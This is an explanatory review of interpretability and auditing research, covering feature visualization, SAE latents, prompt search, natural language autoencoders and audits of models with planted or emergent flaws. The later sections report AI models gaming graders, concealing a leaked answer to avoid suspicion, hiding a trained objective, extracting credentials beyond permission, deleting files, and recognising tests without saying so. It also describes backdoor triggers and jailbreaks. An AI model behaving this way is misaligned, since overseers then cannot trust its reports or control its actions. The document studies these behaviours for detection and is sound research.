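If a generated image of a cat shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units along the way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in GoogLeNet. In each layer, they correlated the activations for a generated image of a class with those for photographs of that class. They put the result on a scale with

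similarity = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where s is the correlation for the generated image, s₀ is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, and s₁ is the average for photographs of the same class. If s₀ is 0.3, s₁ is 0.5 and s is 0.32, the similarity is 0.1.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a generated cat resembled those for a photograph of a cat about as little as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. Geirhos and colleagues accept that activations might reasonably differ in the early layers, which respond to simple textures. The difference in the middle layers is more troubling, because those layers respond to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should share some of those parts with a photograph of one.

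They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is too strong if it means the images carry no information, since participants who saw them predicted responses to photographs with 82% accuracy. The test also covers only output units in one network and one way of generating images. It still undermines the common practice of treating a generated image as a picture of the network's normal computation.

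Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that finds only the inputs with the highest and lowest activation. Consider a unit with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose its activation is lowest, 0, when both inputs are 0, and highest, 1, when both are 1. Two units that fit this description are

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

On the input (1, 0), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. A perfect visualization is identical for both, so it can't even show whether the activation on (1, 0) is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. A linear unit with only one input wouldn't have this problem, because its values at the two ends determine every value in between.

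The theorem implies that, for neural networks in general, any rule for predicting a unit's activation from its visualization will be wrong by at least half the unit's range on some input to some network with that visualization. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never off by more than that, so the visualization doesn't reduce the worst-case error. This is true even if we assume the network was trained in the usual way.

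This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real units with the same visualization differ so much. A researcher who also looks at photographs and at inputs that moderately activate the unit has more information than the theorem assumes. But the result does mean that a visualization can't guarantee that a unit has no other function, which is what a safety auditor would most like to know. A developer could also deliberately build a network whose visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using generated images to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

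### Sparse autoencoder features in an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximisation to SAE latents in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result.

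A latent can have different roles at different steps, so they first found up to three steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active. For each, they optimised a compressed image z. At every update, they mixed in the amount of noise that the model normally receives at that step t:

z_noisy = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the images get noisier. They also penalised values of z outside −3 to 3, because the decoder rarely meets them and turns them into garish colours. Each latent took about a minute on one graphics processor.

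For one latent, the visualization showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset pictures that activated it shared a composition along that diagonal but no object or texture, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from those pictures alone. Another latent produced human figures. Single channels of the same layer gave much less coherent results, such as a mixture of eyes, paws and feathers.

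The method worked only when the search started from an image made by steering the model with the same latent; searches that started from noise ended in noise. This raises the old doubt about learned priors, since the model itself supplied the starting image. For the human-figure latent, steering mostly gave plain grey-blue images, so the figures seem to have come from the optimisation. For the diagonal latent, steering already gave a grey-beige pattern of strokes, so the starting image may have supplied part of the result. The optimised image for the diagonal latent also reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4, which puts it well outside the model's normal range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results only by eye. They did not ask people to predict a latent's response to new images or repeat the layer-by-layer comparison with photographs.

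## Visualizing features in language models

Activation maximisation works on images because a pixel can change by any small amount, but text consists of tokens, and nothing lies between "cat" and "dog". A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, before the first layer, and an algorithm can adjust that vector smoothly. But the best vector usually isn't the embedding of any real token. Suppose two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit's activation is 4 times the product of the two entries. The activation is 1 at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), but 0 at both tokens, so replacing the midpoint with either token loses all the activation. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that attempts to optimise text smoothly failed on BERT, an early Google language model, and had only moderate success on smaller models.

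Researchers instead read existing passages that activate a feature, search for prompts by swapping tokens, or train a second model to write suitable texts.

### The passages behind the "misaligned persona"

The simplest way to interpret a latent is to run the model over a large body of text and read the passages on which the latent is most active. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the latents they had linked to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, they focused on the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly in the steering tests.

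The most effective of the ten latents had the tenth-largest rise in activation. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" latent, while OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), calls it the "misaligned persona" latent. On web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. These include German airmen laughing about firing on a crowded market square, a fan-fiction character plotting to trap someone into marriage, and a man boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. The passages have the same kind of speaker but share little vocabulary. The activation often doesn't peak on the most incriminating words, so the latent seems to track a whole stretch of text.

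Adding the latent's direction to the original model produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, as expected from the label. This is only partly an independent test of the label, because Wang and colleagues had already selected the latent for causing misalignment, so the new evidence is the style of the answers.

In chat data, which gave a better test, the latent was most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. If the latent represents a type of character, it should be more active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play one. Wang and colleagues checked this with 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. A jailbreak with a persona activated the latent more than an ordinary prompt did about 96% of the time, and more than another kind of jailbreak did about 93% of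 the time.

The latent doesn't account for everything that fine-tuning changed. When Wang and colleagues used it to steer the model, the model recommended illegal acts in 54% of its answers to questions that tested for this, but it made no errors on a separate set of factual questions. Models fine-tuned on bad advice got 61% to 92% of those factual questions wrong.

The latent may still be useful as a warning sign. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. But low activation doesn't show that a model is behaving well. Activation stayed fairly low in models that gave some misaligned answers after fine-tuning on text written by people. Those models were also incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different process caused the misaligned answers.

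### One neuron with several meanings

Top passages can also suggest a false meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. On Quora, the top sentences were questions about what a song meant. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list looked consistent, so a researcher with only one of the three corpora would have had no reason to doubt the meaning it suggested.

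To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing which sets were random. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| Sentences shown | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so finding a pattern in a direction is not evidence that the network uses it. Across four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

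Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Suppose each sentence is a point on a plane, and a neuron's activation depends only on how far right the point lies. BERT puts sentences with similar meanings close together, so the rightmost ones in any corpus tend to be neighbours and to share a theme. But different corpora occupy different parts of the plane, so the rightmost questions may be about songs and the rightmost encyclopedia sentences about battles, though the two groups share only their horizontal position. Annotators also differed a great deal in how readily they saw patterns.

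Some directions keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined pairs of neurons and words in four corpora. In nearly 2% of pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily in all four as the neuron's activation increased. By chance, about 2% of pairs would show such a trend in a single corpus, but almost none would show it in all four.

They mainly recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. Wang and colleagues did this with web text and chats. The top passages looked different in each, but one concept, a transgressive character, fits both. SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion than neurons or random directions because SAE training favours rarely active directions, but the BERT experiment didn't test them.

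### Searching for prompts

A corpus also can't reveal a latent's response to text that it doesn't contain. Thompson and colleagues developed evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO) to search for such text. For a prompt t, it maximises

f(t) − λC(t)

where f is the activation and C is the average loss per token, which is low when a language model finds the prompt predictable. The weight λ sets how much fluency matters. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 7 and a loss of 4, while a less natural one has an activation of 10 and a loss of 8. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 6.6 and 9.2, so the second prompt wins. With λ = 1, they are 3 and 2, and the first wins. The best value of λ varies between features, so the method uses eight values at once.

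1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each λ.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help most at each position, and keep the best 512.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one from these lists.
4. Run the model on all the variants, and keep the best one for each λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, keep only one prompt and rebuild the others from it, to escape dead ends.

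As in attribution patching, the gradient only produces a shortlist, and exact runs then decide between the candidates.

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron in Pythia-12B. The resulting prompts contained phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie example, if" that hardly occur in ordinary text. Among 500 million tokens of text, the passages that activated the neuron most at a loss of 4, close to the average for real text, already had high activations. The prompts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more at the same loss.

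The strongest prompts show only part of what the neuron does. Prompts that produced activations above 5 nearly always involved examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. The best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the starting prompt, so a single run can easily miss what a neuron responds to most.

The search did slightly worse than a corpus of 100 million tokens at producing natural text for random directions in the residual stream. For this comparison, Thompson and colleagues limited the search to prompts with a loss below 6, roughly the upper limit for ordinary text.

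### What ContextBench measured

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such searches on 715 tasks. In 205, the aim was to activate an SAE latent in a Gemma or Llama model. In another 500, the aim was to write a new sentence in a short story that would change the model's next word. In the last ten, the aim was to recover the trigger of a backdoor planted in the model.

They also tried two ways of making the prompts more fluent. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrote the candidates. In the other, a language model that can fill gaps in text replaced most of the prompt, keeping the tokens that contributed most to the activation. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when changing any one token alone would make the prompt worse.

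Among outputs with a loss between 3 and 9, standard EPO activated a latent more strongly than the top corpus passages in 95% of cases, and the gap-filling version did so in 97%. GPT-4o did so in only 17% of cases, even when given those passages and an automatically generated description of the latent. The range of 3 to 9 is generous, though, since Thompson and colleagues put the upper limit for ordinary text in Pythia-12B at about 6.

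Some of the prompts exposed bad interpretations. The top passages for one latent suggested that it was about recent celebrities, but names of famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia suggested something else, and GPT-4o wrote the wrong kind of text from that description.

EPO mostly failed to recover backdoor triggers. Graham and colleagues trained some models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. When the password was "flower", EPO found it in 5.1% of attempts, but it never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". EPO changes one token at a time, and part of a password has no effect on the answer, so the search has nothing to guide it towards the rest.

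EPO did much better with an internal target. One model answered wrongly when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO failed to find this kind of trigger by optimising for wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe on examples of the trigger and optimised for the probe's direction instead. Nearly all the resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly. But this method requires examples of the trigger, and someone who already has them has solved most of the problem.

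### Training a model to write the passages

One EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, one run for each of the 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary would take about 13 years. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train one model to write texts for any direction, which avoids a separate search for each latent.

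They start with a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and insert the direction v into its residual stream at a placeholder token. The copy then writes a short text x. The original model reads the text, and its activations h_t at each token t determine the score:

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t)

If the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (3, 1), their cosines with v are 0.6 and 0.82, and the score is the larger one, 0.82. The copy of the model first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for high scores. Nobody has to label the directions, and anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

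De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the trained copy on 512 latents from an SAE that it had not seen in training. They compared its texts with the strongest passages in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The table shows how often the best of one, eight or 64 texts reached each level.

| Texts per latent | Latent activated | At least half the corpus maximum | Above the corpus maximum | Activated, rarest quarter of latents |
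|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 69% | 14% | 50% |
| 8 | 89% | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| 64 | 94% | 81% | 46% | 76% |

The corpus was 50 times smaller than the one Thompson and colleagues used for their neuron, and a larger corpus would probably contain stronger passages. But generating the texts is fast. In another experiment, 16 texts took 1.1 seconds of processor time. At that rate, generating 16 texts for each of 2.1 million latents would take about 27 days.

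Generated texts can also be easier to interpret than corpus passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept from ten options. The model was right 96% of the time with eight generated texts, 61% with eight corpus passages, and 93% with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

Rare latents are harder to activate, as the table's last column shows. With eight texts, the rate was at least 97% in each of the three more common quarters. Results were worse on a finer dictionary of 2 million latents, where eight texts activated only 18% of the rarest quarter and 79% of the most common. The training had used other latents from that dictionary.

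How often texts fail to activate a latent also depends on what the latent responds to. In a sample of about 2,000 latents, eight texts failed to activate 1.6% of the latents for topics and 4.5% of those for words, but 25% of those for lists or tables and 38% of those for fixed templates. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction doesn't contain enough information about the structure in which a list, table or template latent is active. Corpus passages do contain that information. When another language model read 16 of them for each latent, it wrote texts that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of latents. Training the copy further on the latents it had missed made it worse. In one attempt, it activated 26 latents it had previously missed but no longer activated 304 others.

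### Scoring automatic descriptions

Reading the texts that activate each of 2.1 million latents would take one person about 17 years of full-time work at a minute per latent, so researchers have a language model write a description of each latent. They mark the tokens that activate the latent in a set of example texts, and the model describes what those tokens have in common.

Detection is a common way to score a description. A second model, or the same one in a separate run, is given the description and predicts which passages in a new set activate the latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 20 active and 20 inactive passages for each latent. Half of the inactive ones were near misses, with activation just below the SAE's threshold. The score is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 50%. In a variant called fuzzing, tokens in each passage are marked, and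 the model predicts whether the marks are correct.

| Source of the examples | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus passages | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 68% |

Descriptions based on generated texts were too narrow. One latent activated on many ways of reporting a scientific finding, but its generated texts all followed one template about analyses that identified dozens of compounds. The description repeated that template and missed most of the other phrasings. The comparison somewhat favours descriptions based on corpus passages, because the test passages came from similar text.

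That overlap also limits what a high score means. If someone had described BERT's neuron 221 from Quora questions and tested the description on other Quora questions, "asks about the meaning of a song" might have scored well. Descriptions also miss many weak activations. In the lowest of four activation bands, even descriptions based on corpus passages identified only 37% of the active passages.

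The test also contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages, whereas most latents are inactive on most text. Suppose a latent is active on ten passages in a million. A description that matches 71% of active passages and 9% of inactive ones would match about seven of the ten, along with 90,000 false positives. The near misses in the test probably make the 9% false positive rate too high for ordinary text, but even a rate of 0.1% would give 1,000 false positives.

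Finally, detection measures only when a latent is active. Steering showed that adding the misaligned persona latent's direction makes GPT-4o recommend crimes, which even a perfect description of the passages that activate the latent would not have shown.

### Rare latents and hidden triggers

These gaps matter most for behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. For example, a latent that responds to a secret password may never be active in the corpus. It then gets neither a description nor a score, because both require passages that activate it.

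De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to recover planted triggers from a model's weights. They trained 48 small add-ons, each of which reads one direction in the residual stream and, when it detects its trigger, writes another direction that makes the model produce certain words. When the trigger was an ordinary word such as "Norway", 69% of the texts generated from the reading direction contained it. This is an upper bound because they tried both the direction and its opposite and kept whichever did better. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts contained it, though many contained other numbers. The generated texts more often contained the words that the add-ons made the model produce, 85% of the time for word triggers and 21% for codes.

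Automatic description has another problem with rare latents. Claude Sonnet 5, the language model that wrote the descriptions, refused to describe some sets of examples because of their content. It refused for 6 of the 512 latents when given corpus passages and for 56 when given generated texts, and 31 of those 56 were in the rarest quarter. If harmful content caused the refusals, the missing descriptions may include some of those a safety auditor would most want to read.

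Auditors don't always need descriptions of every latent. Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that had revealed the misalignment. The top 100 of the 2.1 million latents, few enough for a person to read, still included the misaligned persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters. OpenAI's later method, latent attribution, also produces a short list, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour. Ranking by the change in activation doesn't, though it can miss a harmful latent that was already active before the fine-tuning.

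## Audits of language models that combine these tools

Auditors can use these tools in sequence. They find a readable feature that suggests why a model misbehaves, intervene on it to test whether it affects the behaviour, and search the training data for the source. Researchers have practised on models with a planted flaw so that they could check the auditors' conclusions.

### A hidden objective for auditors to find

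In 2025, Marks and colleagues held a blind auditing game. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and teams tried to discover it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams succeeded by inspecting active SAE features, one of several techniques used in the game.

The model's objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly, even where their scores are mistaken. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. Its early training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught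 the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only one effect of the objective. Finding the objective itself requires discovering that the model connects its odd habits with known errors in reward models.

Access to the training data seems to explain much of the early success. When Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. An SAE trained on those documents may just be a complicated way to search for them. These successes are therefore weaker evidence that auditors can infer an objective from activations alone.

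### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the audit with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text.

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It produces an estimate of h, written ĥ, from the description alone.

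1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model might be processing at the end of each. The two copies learn to convert activations into these descriptions and back.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to h.
3. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
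4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that the NLA recovers:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Step 1 alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

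This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Step 1 is probably the reason, since some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose.

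The objective doesn't require the text to be true either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs invent details at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

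All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it, but claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked that way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could also infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

### The audit without the training data

For the repeated audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. They built the auditor, an agent, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor could prompt the audited model and, depending on the run, use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data.

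Agents with the NLA sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

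When agents could search only the early training text, the NLA added nothing to plain search. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and looked mainly there.

Some choices made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals.

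The verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its own parameters contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. Some mentions of the paper may therefore come from those parameters rather than from the activation it was describing. This hardly matters for finding out what the model has learned, but it does matter for finding out whether the model was using that knowledge when it recommended chocolate.

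### Traces of narrow training

The way researchers plant flaws may also make them unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each of which had learned its flaw from fine-tuning on a single narrow topic.

They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations across the texts. Suppose two unrelated texts give activations (1, 2) and (3, 0) in the original model, and (1.5, 2) and (3.5, 0) in the fine-tuned one. The difference is (0.5, 0) both times, so fine-tuning has added the same offset whatever the text is about.

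They interpreted the offset by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, then checking which words the model favoured. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". Steering each model with its offset made it write text much like its fine-tuning data.

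An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified at least the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the offset came from overfitting, because a model whose training examples all concern baking can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this with a patch that replaced the fine-tuned model's value along the offset's direction with the original model's. The patched models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if the offset was a side effect of narrow training.

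Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent scored high enough on average to show that it had identified more than the general subject. Ordinary chat training also left few or no traces. Success on a narrowly trained model organism is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find a flaw that arose during normal training.

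### One flaw, many ways to plant it

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns a flaw affects how easily auditors can find it. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing the military.

The researchers used seven training methods. In the most realistic one, they added the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers had used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reran that stage. The other six methods added the quirk to a finished model. A quirk is easier to detect when a model shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until each quirk appeared at roughly the same rate across methods.

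Detection still varied widely. One test used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. The training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk and differed between OLMo and Gemma models. The realistic method usually gave the lowest or second-lowest detection rates with both oracles and steering. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation.

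Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a teacher model that already had it. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models of the same architecture. When the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO, the rate was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural fine-tuning data leaves detectable traces in a model, and that the students lack these traces because they learn only from their teacher's ordinary answers.

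Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues recommend, did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it lowered detection in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so these results may not carry over to deception in a large model. But a method's success on one model organism is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even one with the same quirk.

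### Faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Pre-release audits start from behaviour that nobody deliberately planted in the model. For the safety tests reported in Claude Opus 4.6's system card, Anthropic used tools including attribution graphs, SAE features and "activation oracles", an early form of what it later called the NLA verbalizer.

One investigation covered the whole sequence, from reading activations to examining training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, NLA descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would answer in and almost never mentioned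 others.

The NLA led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the explanation, though the model would have to be retrained without those examples to show how much of the fault they caused.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and attribution graphs supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy but had not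 planned to deceive.

NLAs can also supply the intervention. A researcher edits a description, runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and takes the difference Δ between the two results. Steering then changes the activation to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. If h has a length of 10 and α is 0.5, the change has a length of 5.

In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and used the edited descriptions to steer the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward, and not just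 which word it favoured. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers also tried activation patching. Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyme with "rabbit", and they edited the description to make the model end it with "mouse" instead. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

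### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test. Researchers can search the model's output for phrases such as "this seems to be a test", but a model may represent a situation as a test without mentioning it. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and its output gave no sign of suspicion, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

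To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a grader read the NLA's descriptions for those tokens. They counted a transcript as test-aware if the grader flagged any of the 50. Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents a situation as a test, so they checked whether the measure changed when it should.

They first compared tests with real use. Only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, its programming tool, were flagged, and both were about designing tests. The rate of flagged transcripts was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Next they steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from a direction for test awareness, and the rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations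 to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in each, though several of the changes could be due to chance.

These checks support using the measure to compare situations, but its absolute level means little. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, then with 50 descriptions per transcript it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% of transcripts. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit mention of the test often didn't refer to the test.

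Recognising a test is also hard to distinguish from recognising a type of text. Some descriptions of a programming benchmark named the benchmark, but this may show only that the model recognised the question format.

### Misaligned episodes in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger investigation, in which researchers monitored SAE latents during training for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They flagged a transcript if a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading or writing about the concept. People then read the most worrying groups. In one episode found this way, the model searched the file system for its grading criteria while a latent for "strategic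 manipulation" was active.

The researchers cut off real programming sessions just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, to find out what causes such actions. They then had an earlier version of the model continue from that point many times while they steered it.

| Vectors added | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | less | more |
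| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | more | fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | more | fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Before destructive actions, vectors for positive emotions were more active than in similar sessions where the model stopped to think, and vectors for negative emotions and careful personas were less active. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately. This hypothesis is better supported than a label on a latent would be, because the results with and without steering agree.

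Steering also showed how a label can mislead. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and add a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign. It eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory, and a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active along the way. Subtracting this latent's direction made the search for credentials less likely, as the label suggests, but so did adding it. The model pursued the task by ordinary means after the subtraction, while adding a moderate amount made it refuse more often, calling the task unsafe. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so someone who tested only one direction would have misunderstood it.

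The evidence is weaker for some of the most striking episodes. In one, the model was told not to read certain records, but it ran an overly broad search and saw the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked value with a deliberately wide margin of error, reasoning openly that a very narrow one would look suspicious. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Latents for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active afterwards. Anthropic reports no intervention on these latents, so their activity adds detail to what the model wrote but doesn't show what caused the concealment.

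In another episode, the model used macros against its instructions and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned. The researchers did not test whether this unspoken reasoning affected the output. In a similar case, where the model deleted a test file, the verbalizer referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. They trust the verbalizer here and think their SAE may have been too small to learn the concept. If they are right, failing to find a latent for a worrying concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

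### Tests, training data and newer tools

The Mythos Preview audit also checked whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so. In automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some test awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary programming sessions, the rate was about 0.3%. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

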